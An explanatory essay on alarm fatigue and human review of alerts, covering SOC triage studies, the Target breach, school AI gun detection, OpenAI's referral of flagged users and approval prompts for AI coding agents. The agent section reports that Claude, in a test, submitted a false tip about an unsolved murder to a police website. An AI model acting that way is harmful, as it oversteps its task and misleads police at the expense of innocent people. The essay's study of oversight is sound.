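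A SOC of nine people could not have read all of these alerts. The system handled 6 million of the 14 million automatically, which left about 14,000 a day. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, nine people working eight hours each would get through 864 a day. The detector's raw output is therefore a poor measure of how many alerts an analyst sees, and an even poorer measure of the analyst's alarm fatigue.

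The share of alerts linked to successful attacks is also a poor guide to how hard an attack is to find. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a poorly configured database server and used it to scan other networks and guess passwords. The attack set off 1,101 alerts, all but one from the server after the intruder had taken it over. Four other attacks set off between one and 22 alerts each. In the most difficult case, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and the only alert linked to it was one of 24,921 in the comparison data.

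Four of the 11 attacks set off no network alert. An analyst who assumed that no alert meant no attack would have missed them, however carefully they read the queue. The SOC also had information that the researchers did not, including alerts from individual computers. Across the attack reports, the SOC detected about two-thirds of attacks on the day they happened, and did so more often during working hours, but investigating an attack took 53 days on average.

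Yang and colleagues warn that one SOC can't represent all SOCs. The one they studied protects an open research network that scientists around the world connect to, so it probably sees more attack attempts from outside than a company behind a strict firewall. Even so, their counts are much better evidence than an estimate from memory.

### Analysts who don't mind false positives

For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers, none of whom considered false positives a major problem. But in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

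These findings conflict less than they seem to. Analysts can see false positives every day without considering them a major problem, particularly if most take only seconds to dismiss. The two groups may also have used the term differently. An analyst who calls only the detector's mistakes false positives will count far fewer than one who includes alerts about every outdated copy of Java. Five of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees did worry about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alerts, and other analysts complain about much the same thing but call it false positives.

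The most common complaint in Kokulu and colleagues' interviews was poor visibility. About 71% of analysts and 60% of managers said they did not have a full picture of the network they were protecting, and one manager had no complete list of the company's equipment. Poor visibility makes false alerts slower to check, which may matter more than how many there are. An analyst can dismiss a scan in seconds if a list shows that the source is the company's own security scanner, but may need an hour without the list.

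Neither study can show how common these views are. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people, relying largely on personal contacts. Eighteen agreed, and ten of them were managers, who may not review alerts themselves. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior staff at firms mostly in the security industry.

### Triage when 50% or 86% of alerts are false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether false alerts make people worse at triage. They varied the share of false alerts and scored the decisions of 51 people, mostly students, who acted as junior analysts.

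Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too quickly for anyone to have traveled between them. In one example, an account logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The alert listed the number of successful and failed logins from each city, the type of internet provider and the probability that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be elsewhere. A written playbook gave typical travel times and described innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country while its owner is abroad.

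Each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts to a senior analyst. For one group, 25 of the alerts were false, and for the other, 43 were. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

| Result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Median sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Mean sensitivity | 78% | 69% |
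| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Mean share of decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and its median precision was 47 percentage points lower. (The paper calls this "47% lower", but a fall from 80% to 33% is a relative drop of 59%.)

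Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real alerts were better at learning when not to escalate. But precision would have fallen about as far even if the false alerts had no effect on anyone's judgment. For example, a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity who judged both sets of alerts the same way would have shown a similar drop in precision.

| Alerts | Real alerts escalated | False alerts escalated | Precision |
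|---|---|---|---|
| 25 real, 25 false | 20 | 6.25 | 76% |
| 7 real, 43 false | 5.6 | 10.75 | 34% |

The second reviewer escalates more false alerts only because there are more of them. Blaming fatigue or poorer judgment would require evidence of lower specificity, the share of false alerts correctly dismissed. People who saw more false alerts were, if anything, slightly better at dismissing them. The paper doesn't report specificity, but its averages imply about 77% in the group with more false alerts and 72% in the group with fewer. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), the master's thesis behind the experiment, measured specificity directly and found averages of 74% and 68%, respectively.

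The thesis also makes the other two results less certain. It lists two real and 48 false alerts for the second group, while the paper lists seven and 43. The average times in the two documents are identical, so they almost certainly describe the same sessions, with five alerts relabeled as real. With the thesis's labels, mean sensitivity was 98% in the group with more false alerts and 84% in the other. With the paper's labels, the group with more false alerts had the lower mean. The finding that sensitivity did not change therefore depends on a few alerts whose correct answers were debatable. In *Cry Wolf*, an analysis of the alert set, Roden and Layman (2020) found at least one alert that the weakest participants judged correctly more often than the strongest.

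Differences between the people in each group may partly explain the extra time. Roden reports that he accidentally gave all 20 people in one session the set in which half the alerts were real. Most of the participants who had volunteered outside class were then in the other group, and volunteers took longer, averaging 23.6 minutes compared with 16.7 for all participants. More false alerts may still have slowed people down, since each group had a different mix to learn from, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the difference in motivation.

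The task lasted less than half an hour, so it can't show what months of false alerts do to a working analyst, and only two of the original 52 participants had security experience. Seven of the 50 alerts (14%) were real, a much higher rate than in most SOCs. This difference matters because Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more malicious emails when only 1% of emails were attacks.

Another experiment gives some support to the idea that people need practice on real attacks. Dutt and colleagues (2012), cited by Layman and Roden, trained people on simulated alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on more real alerts caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone took the same test, so the share of real alerts in it can't explain this difference. The result suggests that an analyst who rarely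 sees a real attack may never learn to recognize one well, which is a problem of learning rather than tiredness.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Working analysts did fairly well when researchers tested them on alerts from their own SOC. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to work through six cases that had occurred there weeks earlier. The cases involved more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts used their normal tools, decided whether each case was a true or false alarm, and wrote down why.

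They made the right decision in 60 of 72 instances (83%). They explained 57 of those 60 decisions, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) were correct. The other 35 were wrong or vague.

| Case | Correct answer | Right decisions out of 12 | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Software developers' normal traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
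| Computer contacting an attacker's control server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

(The explanations in the table add up to 23, one more than the total the paper gives.)

The analysts were right 83% of the time, correctly identifying 19 of 24 true alarms and 41 of 48 false ones. That is less impressive given that an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have been right in four of the six cases, or 67%. Two true cases are also too few to show how often the team misses attacks. In both, security software had already blocked the threat. One participant wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", which may be a sensible view of what needs doing, even if it is not the reason the researchers wanted. The answer key is also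 debatable, since the study scored the Windows alarm as false but a footnote calls it true because the computer should never have sent that traffic.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts often decided by intuition. This may be reasonable, because an experienced analyst can recognize normal traffic without being able to say which detail gave it away. The researchers also set a high standard for explanations, which had to be useful to a colleague, and allowed only about five minutes per case. Still, the next analyst has to rely on what the first one wrote, and a note that the traffic looked normal doesn't show whether anyone checked the address.

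Some of the weak explanations that analysts gave for true alarms only repeated the software's output. One analyst copied the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", and others said that the security software had recognized the file as malicious. These decisions were right because the alerts were right. An analyst who used the same reasoning on a wrong alert would make a commission error. The study did not test this with misleading alerts, so these explanations only hint at automation bias.

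The researchers found no clear link between the quality of participants' explanations and their experience or confidence. The best participants compared several log entries with the company's list of equipment and looked for related events. Many participants complained that information was missing when it was available in their tools. Like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine, they had access to the evidence but had trouble finding it or using it in time.

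### Verdicts from AI

The effect of language models on these analysts' decisions is largely untested. A model can read an alert, search the logs and write a verdict with reasons, which seems to be what the analysts lacked. But only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning, and some interviewees distrusted such tools because they expected more false alarms. Moosmann and colleagues did not allow participants to use AI because it was not part of that SOC's work.

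Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, write that few studies have examined how a system's displayed confidence affects analysts' decisions. Their study was a simulation with no analysts and no language model. They trained two standard classifiers to estimate the probability that recorded network traffic was an attack, then applied different rules for what a person might do with that estimate.

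In a simulation where missing an attack counted as ten times as bad as a false escalation, escalating did less harm on average whenever an alert had more than about a 9% chance of being real. The simulated analyst who trusted the displayed number too much escalated only above 70%. This analyst would dismiss an alert with a 30% chance of being real, although dismissing it would do about four times as much harm on average as escalating it.

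The simulated analyst with the 70% rule missed more attacks, and a rule based on the 9% threshold did far less harm. The result shows why a confidence score needs an explanation of how to act on it. The researchers chose the 70% figure themselves, so the result doesn't show that real analysts wait for 70%.

Confidence scores, like precision, depend on the base rate. If a score of 90% is accurate on test data in which half of the events are attacks, the same evidence should give a score of only about 0.9% in a queue where one alert in 1,000 is real.

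The closest evidence on language models comes from experiments on physicians, in which wrong advice from a model made their reasoning less accurate even after they had 20 hours of training. There is no obvious reason why analysts would be immune. Being able to check a claim against the logs should help them, but Moosmann and colleagues' participants often failed to find what they needed in the time they had. A model's written reasons might point analysts to the right record, but they might also make a wrong verdict convincing. An analyst who copied those reasons would leave a better-looking note without having checked anything.

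A useful test would give analysts real cases with a correct verdict from the model, a wrong verdict or no verdict. It would count misses and false reports separately and record whether analysts opened the evidence. Asking them whether they trust the model would not be enough, since the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment followed wrong instructions from an aid they did not consider especially reliable.

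### Target's missed alert

The best-known example of an ignored intrusion alert comes from the American retailer Target. In 2013, attackers installed software on its network to steal customers' payment-card data. A malware detector on which Target had spent $1.6 million months earlier raised an alarm. According to Alahmadi and colleagues' summary, a SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

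People often describe Target's inaction as alarm fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alarm, and note that many SOCs disable automatic responses because they fear that a false alarm would disrupt the business. But Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons for the inaction are unknown. Target said in 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, the team misjudged the activity. Fatigue or distrust of the alarms could well explain that mistake, but so could too little information.

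To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know how many similar alerts the team received that week, how many were false, and what the person who closed the case looked at. The outcome alone is not enough, because an alert that seems unmistakable after a theft may have looked like hundreds of others beforehand.

The alert had also passed human review once. A second team improves detection only if it can act on alerts the first team dismissed. At Target, both teams had to agree before anyone acted, so an alert could fail at either stage. If each team escalates 90% of real attacks and their errors are independent, only 81% pass both reviews.

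### Two reported attacks on water systems

In November 2011, a state intelligence center in Illinois reported that hackers had broken into the control system of a small water district near Springfield and destroyed a pump. A technician examining the failed pump's control system had found a record of a login from an IP address in Russia. News outlets described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility. Within weeks, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

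The login was real but harmless. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system, told Wired that he had logged in five months earlier, on a family holiday in Russia, because the water district had asked him to look at some data. His username was in the log beside the Russian IP address, but nobody had called him before the center sent out its report.

This resembled an "impossible travel" alert with an innocent explanation, except that people found the login only after they had started looking for a cause. Finding such a login in months of records is weak evidence of an attack. If odd but harmless foreign logins happen about once every six months, five months of records would have about a 57% chance of containing at least one without any attack. Even if every real attack left such a login, finding one would raise the odds of an attack by a factor of less than two. The broken pump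 added little evidence, because pumps also fail for ordinary reasons.

The case of Oldsmar, Florida, is less clear. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the city's water treatment plant reported that someone had taken control of his computer remotely and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately changed it back. Three days later, the county sheriff publicly described the incident as a computer intrusion, and federal agencies soon did the same in a warning to other water plants.

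In 2023, Oldsmar's former city manager said that there had been no outside attack and that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said that its investigation could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Many later accounts therefore overstate the evidence when they describe Oldsmar as a proven attack. The operator could still have been right, since investigators can fail to confirm a real attack if the computer's records are poor.

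The operator did not need proof before changing the setting back, because that took seconds and leaving it could have poisoned people. As with the Marines' masks, a wider warning needed stronger evidence. In Illinois, a phone call to the person named in the log could have provided that evidence before the report went out.

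## AI systems that flag people, and AI agents that ask for approval

Nobody checked the alert in the Illinois water case before it became a report. In Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, three people checked and canceled an alert about a high-school student, but armed police still came. The alert came from Omnilert, whose software searches video from a school's existing cameras for visible guns.

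### The canceled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes how review is supposed to work. When the software finds something that looks like a firearm, trained staff in the district's school-safety department look at the image and either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

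The student, who was 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with teammates and a bag of Doritos. The district's timeline covers 19 minutes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school-safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and canceled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
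| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

There seems to have been an earlier check as well. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson explains that the image closely resembled a gun and that it was "verified and forwarded within seconds" to the district. If a person at the company did the verifying, one reviewer passed the false alert, three others stopped it, and the principal then started it again. (CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the police search, but the district's timeline and a state investigation both put it before.)

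According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal acted before she saw that the alert had been canceled. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text canceling the alert. She noticed it only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

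The principal took the alert seriously and looked at the evidence, so this was neither alarm fatigue nor a simple case of automation bias. She lacked the other reviewers' verdict. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. At odds of about 1 to 99 that the gun is real, calling the police makes sense if ignoring a real gun would be at least 99 times as bad as sending officers for nothing, and many people would say it is. If the safety staff correctly cancel 95% of harmless alerts and wrongly cancel 5% of real ones, their cancellation would lower the odds to about 1 to 1,900. The unread cancellation was probably more informative than anything the principal could have seen by enlarging the picture.

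The police department had the same information and also failed to use it. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there, as did the facilitator who helped to cancel it. But the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that mentioned neither the camera software nor the cancellation. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the students' lawsuit alleges the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police. The software sends cancellations to the people on its list, so one would not reach someone who had only the forwarded screenshot. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related point that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved.

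The student said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. An officer could have shot him. Police detained three other teenagers with him. He later went into therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

People still disagree about what the software reacted to. The company blamed the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert. The student saw the image and thought it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, but the student's grandfather was not convinced and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software doesn't settle that question, because a person made the decision to call.

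The superintendent argued that the program had worked, because its job was to raise an alert for people to assess. That is a fair defense of a low detection threshold only if a false alert does no more than take a minute of a reviewer's time. Here, the same alert also went to people who were not supposed to decide anything but could call the police.

### Alert counts from other schools

Kenwood's district had few enough alerts for someone to look at each one. Five thousand alerts in two years, for example, would be about seven a day across all its schools. Neighboring Baltimore uses a different product, Evolv, which scans students as they walk in. According to district figures in CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, 27 high schools have 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% of them set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per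 school. Nearly all are for laptops, cans and drink containers.

The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. If traffic was similar then, staff dealt with about 750,000 alerts over 180 school days. They probably had to check quickly, since 156 bag searches of 15 seconds each take 39 minutes. The low-prevalence effect should make them more likely to miss a weapon, though nobody appears to have tested these staff.

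A school official suggested that the scanners might have found no weapons because they deterred students from bringing them. Students may also not have been bringing weapons in the first place, or the scanners or staff may have missed them. A councilman cited a Federal Trade Commission settlement with Evolv, which included allegations that its scanners had failed to detect weapons in schools several times. Without tests using planted weapons, the absence of finds is consistent with all of these explanations.

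Software that reads students' messages and documents produces a far smaller share of useless alerts than the gun detectors do, at least in one district. In 2025, the Associated Press analyzed records from Lawrence, Kansas, which used a product called Gaggle. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 incidents flagged over ten months to be nonissues, including more than 200 caused by homework. The software's precision was therefore about a third, though this figure relies on the officials' own judgment. The count also excludes threats that the software failed to flag.

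Omnilert's system was also running, but issued no alert, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate and himself in the cafeteria on 22 January 2025. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the gun was not visible to any camera running the detection software. Reviewers made no mistake, because they received no alert. Staff who took the lack of an alert to mean that nobody had a gun would have been relying on the system for places outside its cameras' view.

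Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented a shooting in a real school. Baltimore County officials told a councilman that Omnilert had helped prevent "bad outcomes" in some cases, but they gave no details in their public statement. No controlled study seems to have examined how school staff judge these images, so the effect of hundreds of false alerts on their decisions can only be inferred from other jobs.

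### Deciding whether to report a ChatGPT user

School staff have a picture and a minute or two to decide whether someone has a gun. Reviewers at AI companies have pages of text and usually more time, but they have to judge what a stranger might do later.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT accounts and conversations flagged by automated tools. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, considers any pattern in the user's behavior over time, and can then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. A small number of cases receive a more detailed investigation, with mental-health and behavioral experts advising on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The document doesn't give a deadline for these decisions or the number of cases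 each reviewer handles.

Human reviewers can review only a small share of the cases these companies act on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which is more than any plausible number of reviewers could have read closely. Most of these bans may have had nothing to do with violence, since the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries.

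The best-documented miss concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Fortune (2026). Some urged the company's leaders to do so, but the leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, six of them at the local school.

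The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's threshold for alerting police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company had found no credible or imminent planning. The detector worked, and the reviewers noticed the danger and discussed it, but they decided not to report it because their response criterion was strict.

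OpenAI had reasons to be strict about when to contact police. According to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the same investigation, the company weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause users and their families. It is also unclear whether alerting police would have prevented the attack. They had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

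### How one public miss moves the threshold

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). It could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. Under the new rules, it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. O'Leary also promised regular reviews of the automated detectors' thresholds, which could change how many cases reach a reviewer.

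O'Leary dates some of the changes to several months before her letter, so the shooting was not their only cause. But the pressure that followed it was all toward stronger safety measures. In March, the minister announced that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to further steps (Engadget, *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*). In April, Altman apologized to the town. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

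Signal detection theory can illustrate the effect of a looser threshold, though no company has published the figures needed to calculate it. Suppose 10,000 flagged accounts include ten whose users will go on to attack someone, and reviewers can tell these users from the rest with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, which is within the range published for polygraphs.

| Share of harmless users reported | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
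|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 8.6 | 10 | 12% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 3.6 | 500 | 1.3% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second means reporting about 39 more harmless people for each additional attacker reported, and moving from the second to the third means about 150 more. Either change could be right, depending on what a report does to an innocent person and how often it stops an attack. But even the loosest threshold in the table misses more than three in ten attackers, so another public miss would remain likely and would create the same pressure to loosen the threshold again.

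OpenAI's reviewers may hear about their misses more often than their false alarms, whereas nurses hear more often about their false alarms. Reviewers can learn about a miss from the news, but a family that police visited because of a false alarm has little reason to contact OpenAI and may not know why the officers came. If a reported user never attacks anyone, even the police may be unable to tell whether their visit prevented an attack or the user was never going to commit one.

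OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that this is the company's own figure and has no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it also has no baseline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of the year, but not the company's own referrals for violence, so it doesn't provide a baseline either. The prediction that a looser threshold has produced more false reports is therefore reasonable but unconfirmed. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which will help test the prediction only if they include outcomes.

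One referral that held up concerned a 25-year-old man in Florida who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Super Express' *Planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki z ChatemGPT! AI zawiadomiło służby* says that in May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them thought they showed repeated preparation rather than outbursts of emotion. Police then contacted the woman, who described his jealous and controlling behavior. They also obtained threatening messages he had sent her. The man pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years of supervision.

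The woman's account and the direct messages mattered because they came from outside the flagged chats. A person can vent or write violent fiction to a chatbot, and an officer who can't see the chatbot's replies may find it hard to recognize a story or a game. The guilty plea established that he had made threats, but not that he would have carried them out. His lawyer said he owned no gun.

Reviewers can also undo a correct flag. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that its system deactivated her stalker's account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human safety team restored the account the next day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* adds that, according to the lawsuit, the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. If this is accurate, the reviewers either did not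 read those conversations or did not think they were serious. No court has established which, and plaintiffs tend to select the details that look worst in hindsight.

Cases like these are a poor basis for choosing a threshold. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the scholar Zajko warns that rules written in response to a horrific crime may not prevent similar ones. Nobody seems to have tested the reviewers by giving them old cases with known outcomes, mixed with harmless ones, and counting both the threats they missed and the harmless cases they mistook for threats.

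### AI agents that ask before they act

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Many ask the user for permission before certain actions. The user typically sees the proposed command or change, sometimes with a short explanation. They can take as long as they like to decide, but the agent waits for the answer, so careful review slows the task.

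Most of these prompts appear because of the type of action, not because anything looks wrong. Real threats are therefore likely to be even rarer among them than among intrusion alerts, which respond to something unusual.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. The company published this figure about its own product while introducing a feature that replaces many of the prompts. Like doctors' override rates, an approval rate can't show whether people read the alerts or prompts, because a user who rejects 7% of prompts at random has the same rate as one who carefully rejects the worst 7%.

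Approving without reading can be reasonable if the possible damage is small. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and one action in 10,000 would destroy a day's work, approving a prompt unread loses about three seconds on average, which is less time than reading it would take. But if that action would leak customer records and create 1,000 hours of work, the average loss is six minutes per prompt. A user who has seen only harmless prompts has no direct way to learn which situation they are in, and the customers who would be harmed have no say in how carefully the user reads.

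Some users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's figures from February 2026 show that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. This could be alarm fatigue, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from checking every step to supervising the work more generally. The figures don't show whether they catch more harmful actions that way.

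Reviewers may also approve a harmful action because it looks ordinary. During a test, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. A user who saw only a request to submit a web form might well have approved it, because the request wouldn't have shown the false tip. If the tip had got through, detectives could have wasted time on it or investigated an innocent person.

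Developers also monitor their own agents and have staff review the alerts. Much less is public about this work, including how many alerts each person reads, how many are false and how long a decision takes. Customers' approval rates don't show how well staff review alerts, because staff usually see an action after it has happened and may have to read a long record of the agent's work to understand it. That record can include the agent's stated reasons for its actions. The experiments on physicians suggest that fluent explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, but they tested medical advice, not explanations of suspicious behavior.

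There seems to be no published experiment that hides harmful actions among ordinary approval prompts and measures how many of those actions working developers catch after weeks of use. There also seems to be no such experiment on staff who review alerts about their company's agents. These staff may have more expertise than a customer, but their employer would have to stop using the agent if they confirmed a serious alert.

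## What reduces missed threats and false reports

An organization can change what its detector flags, which alerts reach the queue, how people review them, or what happens before others act on a report. Most of these changes reduce one kind of error but risk increasing another. A study that counts only alarms, or only misses, can therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement.

### Fewer alarms from the detector

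Many bedside alarms sound because a reading has drifted just past a limit or crossed it for a few seconds. A hospital can reduce these alarms by widening the limit or making the monitor wait before sounding. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies of programs to reduce alarms. In one, a randomized trial, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. The alarms between 85% and 90% had probably been prompting nurses to act before oxygen fell further. Many of them may have looked like a nuisance because the nurses' response prevented anything worse.

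Based on an estimate from the same trial's data, a 15-second delay would have removed a similar number of alarms, since many low-oxygen episodes end within seconds. But staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

Five of the eight studies combined several measures, so their results can't be attributed to any one measure. One hospital monitored all its high-risk patients, using wider alarm limits and alarm delays. It recorded only four alarms per patient per day, and had fewer emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care. The extra monitoring alone could explain the better outcomes. A children's program that also changed electrodes daily and stopped monitoring patients who no longer needed it reported no missed emergencies.

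Only four of the eight studies met Paine and colleagues' standard for a lower risk of bias, which included measuring patient safety. Even those four can't rule out rare harm. If a program covers 1,000 patients without a missed emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as about three per 1,000. The review compares the programs by alarm counts and patient safety, so it doesn't show whether nurses responded faster to the alarms that remained.

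Fresh electrodes and disposable wires give the monitor a cleaner signal. This can prevent false alarms without loosening the alarm limits, which would delay alarms until a patient was sicker. Paine and colleagues call these measures promising but unproven.

Engineers have mostly pursued the same goal with software. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) reviews 69 publications, most of which try to remove technically false alarms, such as those caused by a patient's movement. Fewer deal with alarms that are true but need no action. According to the review, strong evidence shows that software can relieve alarm fatigue, but no standard measure of that fatigue exists. The evidence that software reduces alarms is therefore better than the evidence that it reduces fatigue.

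Removing irrelevant alerts may help people find real threats. In *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020), 124 students in 63 groups looked for two simulated attacks in a university's recorded network traffic. The researchers switched off 14% of the active detection rules for about half of the groups, chosen at random. The disabled rules covered things like chat software, which the university did not prohibit, and neither attack would have triggered them.

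Of the groups that had the rules off, and so saw fewer irrelevant alerts, 71% reported at least one attack, compared with 57% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer for the quieter attack, which raised a single high-priority alert. The groups with the rules off had about three times the odds of reporting it. However, an organization that turned the rules off would lose their alerts if an intruder later used one of the tools they covered.

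### Alarms that show how likely a threat is

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, although the detector has often calculated a score. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, conveys some of that information, for example with amber for a possible threat and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) on people who tracked a moving target while judging numbers on a second display. Alerts that indicated likelihood through color or synthetic speech could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

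The intrusion example shows both the benefits and the limits of grading alerts. The detector produced about 20 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose it marks 60% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones as red.

| Level | True alerts | False alerts | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 100 | 11% |
| Amber | 8 | 9,900 | 0.08% |

A red alert is now well worth checking, but a busy reviewer may stop opening amber alerts, which contain two in five of the real attacks. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as the effort of checking an alert, ignoring amber alerts is even the right decision, because far fewer than one in 100 is real. Grading directs attention to the alerts most likely to matter, but it can also make ignoring the rest official policy.

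Grouping related alerts also shortens the queue. DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues describe, groups security events that occurred in similar circumstances so that analysts can label each group instead of each event. Its developers reported that it reduced workload by 90.5%. However, an analyst who wrongly labels a group as harmless may dismiss every attack in it.

### Software that sorts the queue

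A filter removes alerts before anyone sees them. According to Ndichu and colleagues, designers usually try to suppress as many alerts as possible while filtering out no more than a fixed share of real threats, typically under 2% in working systems.

Such a filter could greatly help the team in the intrusion example. If it removed 90% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones, about 1,000 false and 19.4 true alerts would remain. Reading them at 12 an hour would take 85 hours instead of 835. Without the filter, a team that could read only 1,000 alerts a day, chosen at random, would see about two of the true ones. Losing 0.4 true alerts would be a small loss by comparison, provided that the filter worked as well on the team's own network as in testing.

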